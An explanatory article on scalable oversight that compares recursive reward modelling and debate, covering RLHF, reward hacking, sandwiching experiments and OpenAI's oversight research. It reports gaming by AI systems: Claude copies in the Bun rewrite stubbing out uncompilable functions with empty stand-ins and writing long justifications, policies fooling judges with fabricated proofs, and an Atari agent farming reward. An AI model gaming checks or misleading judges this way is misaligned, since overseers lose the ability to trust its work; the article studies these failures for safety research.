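# Judge-based oversight of AI: recursive reward modelling and market-making compared with debate

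## Judging work the judge could not do

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback on an AI system's work when the overseer could not do, or fully check, that work alone. Developers train language models partly on judgements of their output, so an overseer who misjudges the output also trains the model badly. Recursive reward modelling, debate and market-making are three proposed approaches. Each leaves the final verdict to a judge, either a human or a weaker model, and uses other models to help the judge. Researchers have tested debate far more than the other two, so it is the natural standard of comparison.

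### A change of a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, had a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 copies of the model working at once, over 11 days, on a change that added just over a million lines. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far faster than anyone reads code, so Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on review by other copies of Claude. Each copy that wrote code had at least two reviewers, which saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong and find out how.

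These reviewers caught faults that a quick reading would have missed. One piece of code compiled and looked plausible, but it passed a block of memory to a library and then released it before the library used it. At another stage, copies of Claude were told to get every part of the program to compile, so they replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and added long comments justifying workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The finished translation still broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed.

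The newsletter writer Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says this success depended on an engineer who knew the code very well and a test suite so thorough that passing it meant the program worked. Few tasks have a test suite that thorough. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can take in all the relevant facts, and evidence of how a design turned out arrives perhaps ten years later. A judge who must approve one of the designs today has to rely largely on how convincing it looks.

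Even for changes of ordinary size, how convincing code looks is a poor guide to its quality. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In one Python project, they scored each request by how closely any function it added resembled an existing one, a sign of needless duplication. AI agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153. Yet across a wider set of 3,858 requests, reviewers' comments on the agents' work contained less anger and disgust than their comments on human work. Huang, Chen and colleagues suspect that plausible code makes reviewers less careful. This is a conjecture, since the duplication figures come from a single project and the software that classified the comments was trained on general English, not technical discussion. Many reviewers also leave little trace of scrutiny. *Reviewing Beyond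 the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which the median pull request drew no comment on any line of its code, whether it came from an agent or a person.

This does not mean that AI-written code is generally worse than human code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that projects later reversed 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% of human changes and 14.5% of changes from Devin, another agent. But approval is weak evidence about any particular change, which matters more once developers use approval to train the model.

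### From approval to reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts to get higher rewards. The system being trained is called the policy. Strictly, a policy is a rule that maps everything the system has seen and done so far to probabilities for its next action. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text.

Tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score that can serve as the reward, as a video game does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from people. A user gives feedback on samples of the policy's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the policy trains on the predictions as its reward. The user does not have to rate every attempt or know how to do the task, but must be able to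 recognise when it has gone well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the common form of this for language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the standard version, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, the reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit the scores so that the difference between them predicts the choice:

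$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy before this training. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same mathematics but replaces the human raters with an AI judge. This is easier to scale, but the policy learns from one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots.

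In both cases, the policy is trained on a reward the developers can compute, $\tilde r$, which stands in for what they actually want, $r^*$. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. Wang and colleagues explain why more training can make this worse. Early on, high scores mostly go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. A single number also hides differences between outputs. If the judge cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated one, both earn the same reward, and the fabricated one usually takes less work to produce.

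A policy can learn to mislead the judge without any intention to deceive. If it tries many things and keeps whatever scores well, it will keep faults that the judge mistakes for improvements along with real improvements, because the reward does not distinguish between them. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might maintain "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

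### A training signal and a check on finished work

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two jobs a judge can do. One is to supply a training signal that makes honesty the policy's best strategy. The other is to catch a finished model when it says something false or does something bad.

When a judge checks finished work, a mistake lets one fault through but doesn't change the model. In training, the judge's verdicts change the policy, so the policy can learn to produce the faults that the judge regularly misses. The empty stand-ins in the Bun project belong to the first case, and one edit to the instructions dealt with them. If a training process had rewarded the same model for every part that compiled, it would have strengthened the model's habit of writing stand-ins.

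The two jobs also call for different judges, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built an automated code reviewer at OpenAI. A checker used in training can afford false alarms, since its purpose is to catch as many errors as possible, and developers can give it extra information about the task. A reviewer for working programmers has to guess at intentions from incomplete specifications, and people stop using it if it is slow or noisy. Its comments therefore have to be worth the trouble of reading them. If a comment is correct with probability $p$, the quantity to maximise is

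$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the harm that a false alarm does. The team accepted that the reviewer would miss some real faults in exchange for fewer spurious comments.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. These figures are good evidence that the reviewer is useful, but they don't show how many faults it missed or how well it would work if a policy were trained against it. Trębacz and colleagues expect problems if the same verifier is used both to review code and to train the policy, because the policy may learn to satisfy it by producing overcautious or stylised code. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

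The same distinction applies to experiments on oversight. An experiment with fixed models can measure how well a judge handles the arguments those models happen to give, but not what arguments they would learn to give if the judge's verdicts were used to reward them.

### Dividing the assessment

The three protocols start from the observation that a judge who cannot assess a whole piece of work may still be able to assess parts of it. Nobody can judge a million lines of code by reading them, but a competent programmer can tell whether ten lines release the same memory twice, once somebody has pointed them out. The protocols therefore give part of the assessment to other models (the helpers) and leave the verdict to the judge. In recursive reward modelling, helpers trained by reward modelling on narrower evaluation tasks assist the judge with a harder one. In debate, two models argue opposing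 sides before the judge. In market-making, one model predicts the judge's final view while another looks for arguments that would shift the prediction.

Their common ancestor is iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested in a 2018 paper. A human, H, answers a question too big for one person with help from several copies of a model, X. H asks sub-questions one at a time, a copy of X answers each, and after a fixed number of rounds H works out a final answer from the replies. For the two transit designs, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risk, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. X then learns to produce the final answer by itself. This makes X a better assistant, so H and X together give better answers for X to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the notation Amp(M) for the step in which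 a human answers with access to a model M, and many of the proposals it lists build on this framework. There is no external answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends on how H divides questions and weighs the replies. The scheme works only if H with several copies does better than one copy alone. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program replaced H on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, where ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether people can divide up real questions. They trained X by imitation, but suggested that the human-and-model team could also define a reward for X to maximise, which is how the later protocols use such teams.

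### How experimenters measure a protocol

To test whether a protocol helps, experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side. In the random version, the experimenters assign the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. In the open version, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

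Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues regard both versions as flawed baselines. A protocol that beats random consultancy has shown that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time, which is not a demanding test. Open consultancy flatters the judge, because current models mostly choose the truth. In a check on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed every word would have looked excellent while overseeing nothing. They propose to measure what the model gains by honesty, as the difference

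$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, a modest advantage for the truth. In the paper's small experiment, with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, honesty had less of an advantage under consultancy than when the judge heard no argument, or when the judge read one argument and could not reply, which is the paper's simplified model of RLHF. Conversation with the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

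Experimenters also need to know the right answers while keeping them from the judge. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, achieves this by using a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts assess how well they did only at the end. The non-experts represent humanity overseeing more capable systems, except that here the experts can check the result.

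*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified trial. Hired participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an unreliable assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exams, and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

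| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, pooled answers | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but worse than the experts. The trial was easier than real oversight in several ways. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could see which of their strategies worked, and nobody trained the model on their verdicts. On each task, the researchers also left out one of the five participants, who had outscored the model without help. Even so, pooled answers with the highest possible confidence were wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Later researchers have created the gap between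 judge and model in other ways, by hiding from the judge a text that the helpers can read, using a weaker model as the judge, or giving only the helpers a tool such as a calculator.

Researchers disagree about what a limited judge can settle under the three protocols, whether hard questions break into parts that such a judge can check, and whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. They also disagree about whether the helpers' rewards favour honest answers, and whether the helpers might collude or share the same errors. They dispute how reliably the judge can evaluate arguments, and whether it stays reliable when a policy trains on its verdicts.

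## Recursive reward modelling and the case for trained helpers

Recursive reward modelling (RRM) uses reward modelling first to train helpers, then to train a policy whose work the helpers assist a judge in rating. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2018 for outcomes that an unaided person cannot assess, such as machine code, the internal activations of a neural network, or the delayed effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

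### Two assumptions

The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning systems can already learn concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

"Intentions" here includes things a user might never think to mention, such as leaving the off switch alone. Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function always exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the system behaves acceptably. If $H$ is not empty, a reward function that rewards only histories in $H$ makes acceptable behaviour the best strategy. They acknowledge that a reward model might still fail to learn such a function from a practical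 amount of feedback, or might give the wrong rewards in unfamiliar situations.

The user's own judgement may also fail in unfamiliar situations. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised this problem in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong. He compared the user to an AI that has learned what is good only within a narrow range of situations and extrapolates at random beyond it. An agent that faithfully optimised those random judgements would hardly count as aligned. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which deals with aligning one agent to one user.

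The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights, or it can mean something close to what it does in complexity theory. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike pointed out that he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, although he couldn't do one himself. This assumption also makes the recursion possible because, if it holds, helping to evaluate a piece of work is easier than producing it.

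Leike and colleagues note that tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, are an exception. Confirming that "yes" is correct amounts to answering the question, so checking saves no work. They propose asking for an explanation as well, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This works only if the judge can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one.

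### The training loop

In the simplest version, developers train one agent after another. Call them $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on.

1. The developers choose an evaluation task that the judge can rate directly, such as checking the spelling and grammar of a novel.
2. The judge rates samples of $A_1$'s work on this task. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and $A_1$ trains on the predictions.
3. A new policy, $A_2$, attempts a harder task. $A_1$ reports on each attempt, and the judge rates the attempt with the report at hand.
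4. A second reward model learns to predict these assisted ratings, and $A_2$ trains on its predictions.
5. If $A_2$'s task was itself a form of evaluation, $A_2$ becomes a helper in the training of $A_3$, and the cycle repeats.

A helper might, for example, summarise large amounts of data, solve a sub-problem that the judge has separated out, or interpret the policy's internal workings. For the scheme to scale, each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate.

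Explanations of RRM sometimes omit this condition. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI courses, describes a chain in which agent A learns to write code and then helps a person evaluate the code of a more powerful agent B. In the 2018 proposal, the helper learns a different task from the policy's and need not be a weaker model. It may share the policy's parameters or even be a copy of the policy. Leike and colleagues also suggest that it might be better to train all the agents together, so that each helper practises on the kind of work it will assess.

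The judge has to keep rating while the policy trains. Leike described what can happen otherwise in the Atari game Hero, where players score points by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The reward model counted the shot as a hit, so the agent collected the reward again and again without killing the spider. A person who sees this can give it a low rating, and the reward model can learn from that rating.

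### A research paper as a tree

With several helpers, the chain becomes a tree. In one example from the 2018 paper, a policy runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper about them. The judge wants to know whether the policy performed the experiments correctly and reported them accurately, and whether the paper is clear, interesting and new, and helpers can look into each of these questions. In slides by Leike (2019), the helpers give the simplest possible reports, three answers of "yes" and one of "not applicable", and the whole paper gets a thumbs-up.

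Some reports will themselves be too hard to rate. Leike's method in the 2019 interview was to ask of each report how one would evaluate it, and to keep dividing until every remaining task was one that a person could judge unaided. For the research paper, part of the tree might look like this, from the bottom up:

| Level | Agent's task | What it reports or produces | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
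| Bottom | Rerun the analysis | Figures that came out differently | Whether the report is accurate, after repeating a few calculations |
| Bottom | Look for missing data | Results that the paper leaves out | Whether the report is accurate, after looking at the records |
| Middle | Check the experiments | Mistakes in method and how serious they are | Whether the mistakes are real, using both bottom reports |
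| Middle | Check novelty | The closest earlier papers | Whether those papers already contain the finding |
| Top | Write the paper | The finished paper | An overall rating, using the middle reports |

Training runs in the same order. The person first rates the bottom helpers without assistance, then uses their reports to train the helper that checks experiments, and finally uses reports from the middle level to rate papers. Consulting the whole tree for every paper would be slow, so Leike proposed training a single reward model to predict the rating that the whole tree, including its people, would produce, and using those predictions to reward the policy.

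People make decisions at every level, from checking facts at the bottom to weighing reports against each other at the top, for instance when an exciting result rests on an untidy analysis. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers only have to evaluate their own staff, with help from other teams, and the chief executive never inspects most of the work. As the tree grows, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and depend more on helpers they have come to trust.

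The list of things to check has to be complete, because nothing constrains the policy on an aspect that nobody assesses. If no branch of the tree covered the safety of the experiments, the policy could choose dangerous ones whenever they gave more striking results. Leike expected human experts to draw up these lists by hand at first, and guessed that trees three to five levels deep would be enough for many tasks. For harder cases, the 2018 paper suggests training one agent to propose a division and another to point out what the division omits.

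### How RRM differs from amplification

RRM resembles iterated amplification, in which a person answers a big question with the help of several copies of a model. In a comment on Vika's announcement, Wei Dai asked whether RRM was just part of Christiano's existing programme. Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". He and his co-authors had understood amplification to be what their paper calls imitating expert reasoning, which they saw as quite different from RRM.

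Christiano replied with a broader definition, in which iterated amplification alternates between two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task and calling on the agent for each piece. Distillation then trains an efficient agent from the resulting stronger but slower system. RRM fits this definition because the judge with helpers is the stronger system and reward modelling is the distillation. Christiano understood, however, that the DeepMind team had arrived at RRM mostly independently.

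Recursive reward modelling differs in substance from the narrower version, which trains by imitation. Leike and colleagues illustrate imitation with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops and homes store them, and then combine the answers. The model learns to divide the question and combine the answers as the expert does.

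Leike explained to one reader of the announcement that the policy in RRM does not have to divide its task, and that "decomposition only happens on the evaluation". The reader had assumed that RRM would similarly divide a sum such as 1+2+3+4. In Leike's example, the policy proposes a plan and a helper names the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and rates the plan accordingly. A policy trained this way could estimate the pineapples by any method it found, while helpers checked its sources and arithmetic.

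This freedom is the main attraction of RRM over imitation. A policy trained on judged outcomes can find solutions that no expert would have tried, whereas a perfect imitator can only be faster and more consistent than the person it copies. Leike's standard example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

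The same freedom makes the policy harder to understand. Leike and colleagues concede that systems trained to imitate expert reasoning are meant to be easier to interpret and trust. A judge in RRM can give feedback on how the policy reached its result but doesn't have to, and may be unable to if the policy's workings are hard to follow. Unsound methods that produce good results could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

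### Why its supporters favour it

RRM requires few new methods. A company that already uses RLHF has raters, reward models and a way to train policies on those models, so it only needs to add helpers for the raters. Any improvement in reward models or reinforcement learning also improves RRM. Researchers can also study parts of it separately. For example, they can hide a video game's score from the learning algorithm, use the score to simulate a user's feedback, and then measure how far the learned reward differs from the score.

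Recursive reward modelling also suits systems that take actions. In 2019 Leike contrasted his approach with work at OpenAI and the research organisation Ought, which focused on question answering and language models. He expected people to build agents that take long sequences of actions, and wanted a method that could reward such an agent for the result. The translation of Bun was this kind of task, since what mattered was whether the program worked at the end.

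RRM does not need an opponent either. A helper can summarise a document, run a benchmark or find a source without arguing for either side. Leike and colleagues say debate assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying, and ask whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check. RRM avoids that assumption, but it can still resemble debate. Leike noted the similarity in his example of the plan and its weakness, where the policy wins if the plan passes and the helper wins if it fails. Leaving out the opponent also has a drawback, because no rival has a reason to expose a helper's mistakes.

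In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) added the more modest argument that RRM "won't scale indefinitely" but only has to scale far enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems could then look for better methods.

Leike also said that a judge should reject work that nobody can check. Suppose a policy writes code that relies on a certain number being prime. The policy's guesses about primes are reliable, but it can offer no evidence for this one. A helper can point out that the evidence is missing, and the judge can then reject the code. This rule excludes good code as well as sabotage, so developers may have to accept slower programs. Leike thought this would matter less for research inside a company than for a product that has to compete in a market.

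RRM would be impractical for some tasks. Leike described a model that predicts biological processes well enough to design a drug but cannot explain why the drug is safe. Human trials would miss side effects that appear very slowly, so RRM would not work well for such a model without large safety margins. In 2019 he also doubted that RRM would suit moral philosophy, where it is hard to find facts to support the lowest level of a tree.

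### From DeepMind to OpenAI

RRM grew out of earlier work on learning from human feedback that DeepMind and OpenAI did together. DeepMind (2017) credits that work to Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, all later authors of the RRM paper, and to Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI. At the end of 2019 the recursive part was still, in Leike's words, "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task that was too hard for a person to rate directly but easy enough for the systems of the time. Leike considered chess with an amateur as the judge, assisted by an agent that coloured the threatened squares, but thought researchers could learn much the same from simpler experiments.

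Language models offered better tasks. Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, and that year Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book. Raters could use the summaries of the parts to judge the summary of the whole. The project falls somewhere between RRM and amplification by imitation, because it divided the task as well as its evaluation and trained the model partly to imitate summaries written by people.

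By August 2022, RRM was the basis of OpenAI's main effort to help people evaluate its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, lists the book summaries and three other projects as part of this effort. In one, a model browsed the web and supplied quotations and links so that raters could check facts. In another, a model criticised its own summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws. In the third, the team was collecting coding tasks that people could not rate reliably without help. As OpenAI described them, these projects each gave raters one kind of help, whereas the 2018 tree combines reports on many aspects of the same work.

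The label soon became less prominent. In his February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said he had ideas to present but no solutions. That July, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to work out how to align systems much more capable than people. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike called scalable oversight a "portfolio of ideas and techniques" and named RRM alongside debate, iterated amplification and market-making.

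The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Schulman and Wu had also left (Fortune, 2024), so all three people who wrote the 2022 plan were gone.

OpenAI published one of the plan's clearest results a month after Leike resigned. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that the team's scalable oversight group trained with RLHF to point out faults in code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that the company was beginning to give such critics to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. That would complete the RRM loop with a single level of helpers, since people's ratings train the critic, which then helps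 people produce the ratings that train the next model.

Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, later worked on OpenAI's automated code reviewer, and she and her colleagues say that CriticGPT shaped their methods. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. RRM would use a trained critic's help to reward the policy, but this reviewer's comments on finished code are not used that way. The same model also writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots.

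A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. It resembles the list of aspects near the top of an RRM tree, but it does not by itself include a trained helper for each criterion. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, suggests that in some areas of alignment research people could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it is hard to exploit. A model that writes the rubric does roughly the same job as the agent proposed in the 2018 paper, which would suggest how to divide an evaluation. This resemblance does not show that people who use rubrics took the idea from RRM.

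Leike, who now works at Anthropic, also reports that his team spent a good part of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks and made little progress. These tasks have no clear measure of success, and reward modelling was originally proposed for tasks of this kind. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little to improve. He doesn't say which protocols the team tried, so the lack of progress can't be attributed to RRM in particular.

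The other part of the 2022 plan, using AI to do alignment research, has continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using language models to research scalable oversight.

### Errors that pass upward

Supporters of RRM concede that mistakes may accumulate. A helper's report influences the judge's ratings, the ratings train a reward model, and the reward model trains the next agent. According to Leike, if the rewards at the bottom level are slightly inaccurate, the rewards one level up may be even less accurate.

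Errors could compound quickly across levels. Suppose each level gives the right verdict 95% of the time when the level below is right, and never when the level below is wrong. After $k$ levels the verdict is right with probability $0.95^k$, which is about 86% for three levels and 77% for five. A real tree might do better, because a person higher up may notice that a report makes no sense.

It might also do worse, because training can push a policy towards a helper's errors. Suppose the helper that looks for missing data overlooks one way of hiding unwelcome results. Papers that hide results this way will seem to have stronger findings and earn higher ratings, so the policy will learn to do it more often. If that policy later helps to evaluate other research, it may approve the same fault there. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases and vulnerabilities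 in the assistant.

Leike and colleagues hoped training could correct itself, for instance by using several agents together or by training agents to look for mistakes. In 2022 Leike added that people should keep evaluating each helper's task separately and keep supervising the systems after deployment. If developers could put a limit on the accumulated error, and if reward modelling produced aligned agents, the case for the hierarchy would resemble a proof by induction: the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps people train an aligned successor. Without such a limit, the step from one agent to the next fails. In 2019 Leike said his team had not yet done much work on how errors accumulate.

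## Debate and the case for an opponent

Debate rewards each of two models for exposing the other's mistakes, an incentive that the helpers in RRM lack. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification better. When an answer is too hard for a person to judge, a second model could point out its flaws. But a supposed flaw may also be spurious or hard to judge, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. The exchange continues until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement.

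### A round of debate

The simplest version works like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater gains what the other loses.

If the verdict gives one debater a reward of $r$, between 0 and 1, the other receives $1-r$. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked an AI judge for eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured one debater, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting ½ from each would make it zero-sum without changing which strategies are best.

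Usually one model plays both sides, a method called self-play that had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Each debater faces an opponent of equal ability, which gets stronger as the model improves. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer. They can also train a reward model to predict human verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. For a system that acts in the world, the 2018 proposal requires a separate debate about each action, whereas RRM can rate a whole sequence of actions by its result.

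In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer and compete to support it best, so neither is forced to lie. Many experiments instead assign one debater a wrong answer, because this makes it easy to measure how often the honest debater wins.

### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after Bob said Bali, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

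A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and Alaskan summers, with replies to each point and replies to the replies, forming a tree of possible arguments. If a debater could choose among ten statements at every turn, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, but the judge reads only one. That single path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, since either would have taken a better path if it had found one. Similarly, a novice who can't assess any single move in Go can still learn which of two strong players is better by counting the score at the end.

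The opponent decomposes the problem by choosing which sub-claim to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes only one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can decide the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

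Recursive reward modelling needs a complete list of things to check, whereas debate rewards an opposing model for finding the weakest point. The judge therefore has less to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even complex tasks may require very few human judgements.

The drawback is that the verdict on the whole answer may depend on one small point. This is reasonable when a single false step ruins the argument, as in a proof, but less so when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge. They also want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled, because otherwise debaters would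 still give confident answers to questions that are too hard.

### Turns and critics

When debaters speak in sequence, the later speaker can respond to what the other has just said, which may be an unfair advantage. In a simultaneous debate, both write each statement having seen only the earlier rounds. This treats the two sides equally, but Irving and colleagues warn that it may be noisier or harder to learn. The debate can also be held twice, with the order reversed the second time, but this doubles the judge's reading.

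In the generator-and-critic version, only one debater produces an answer. Kenton and colleagues had the generator solve a mathematics problem and the critic argue that the solution was wrong. In a longer version, the generator could then reply. This form suits work such as a program or a report, where the judge needs to know whether it is sound and a rival version would add little. The critic has a reason to attack correct work, since its reward is $1-r$ whether the solution is right or wrong. In one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still got a higher reward if it persuaded the judge to reject them.

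In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic chooses whether to agree. Both debaters can then win, so they are no longer strictly opposed as in the original game, and the critic acts more as a checker than as an advocate.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The case for debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues expect each debater to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the premise as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

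One reason debate may favour honesty is that a liar has to defend every claim it makes, while its opponent needs to refute only one. The rules can strengthen this advantage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a rule from the original proposal that judges should vote against any debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, the best debaters will never lie if lies are easier to refute than truths.

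Lies also have to fit the surrounding facts. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, while the judge sees only one pixel from each debater. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, defending "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until the two disagree about one pixel that Alice can reveal. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

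"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't. However, the dishonest program could not misreport a pixel, while the evidence in most real disputes can be falsified.

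An opponent in a debate can also quote evidence that a lone advocate leaves out or obscures. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

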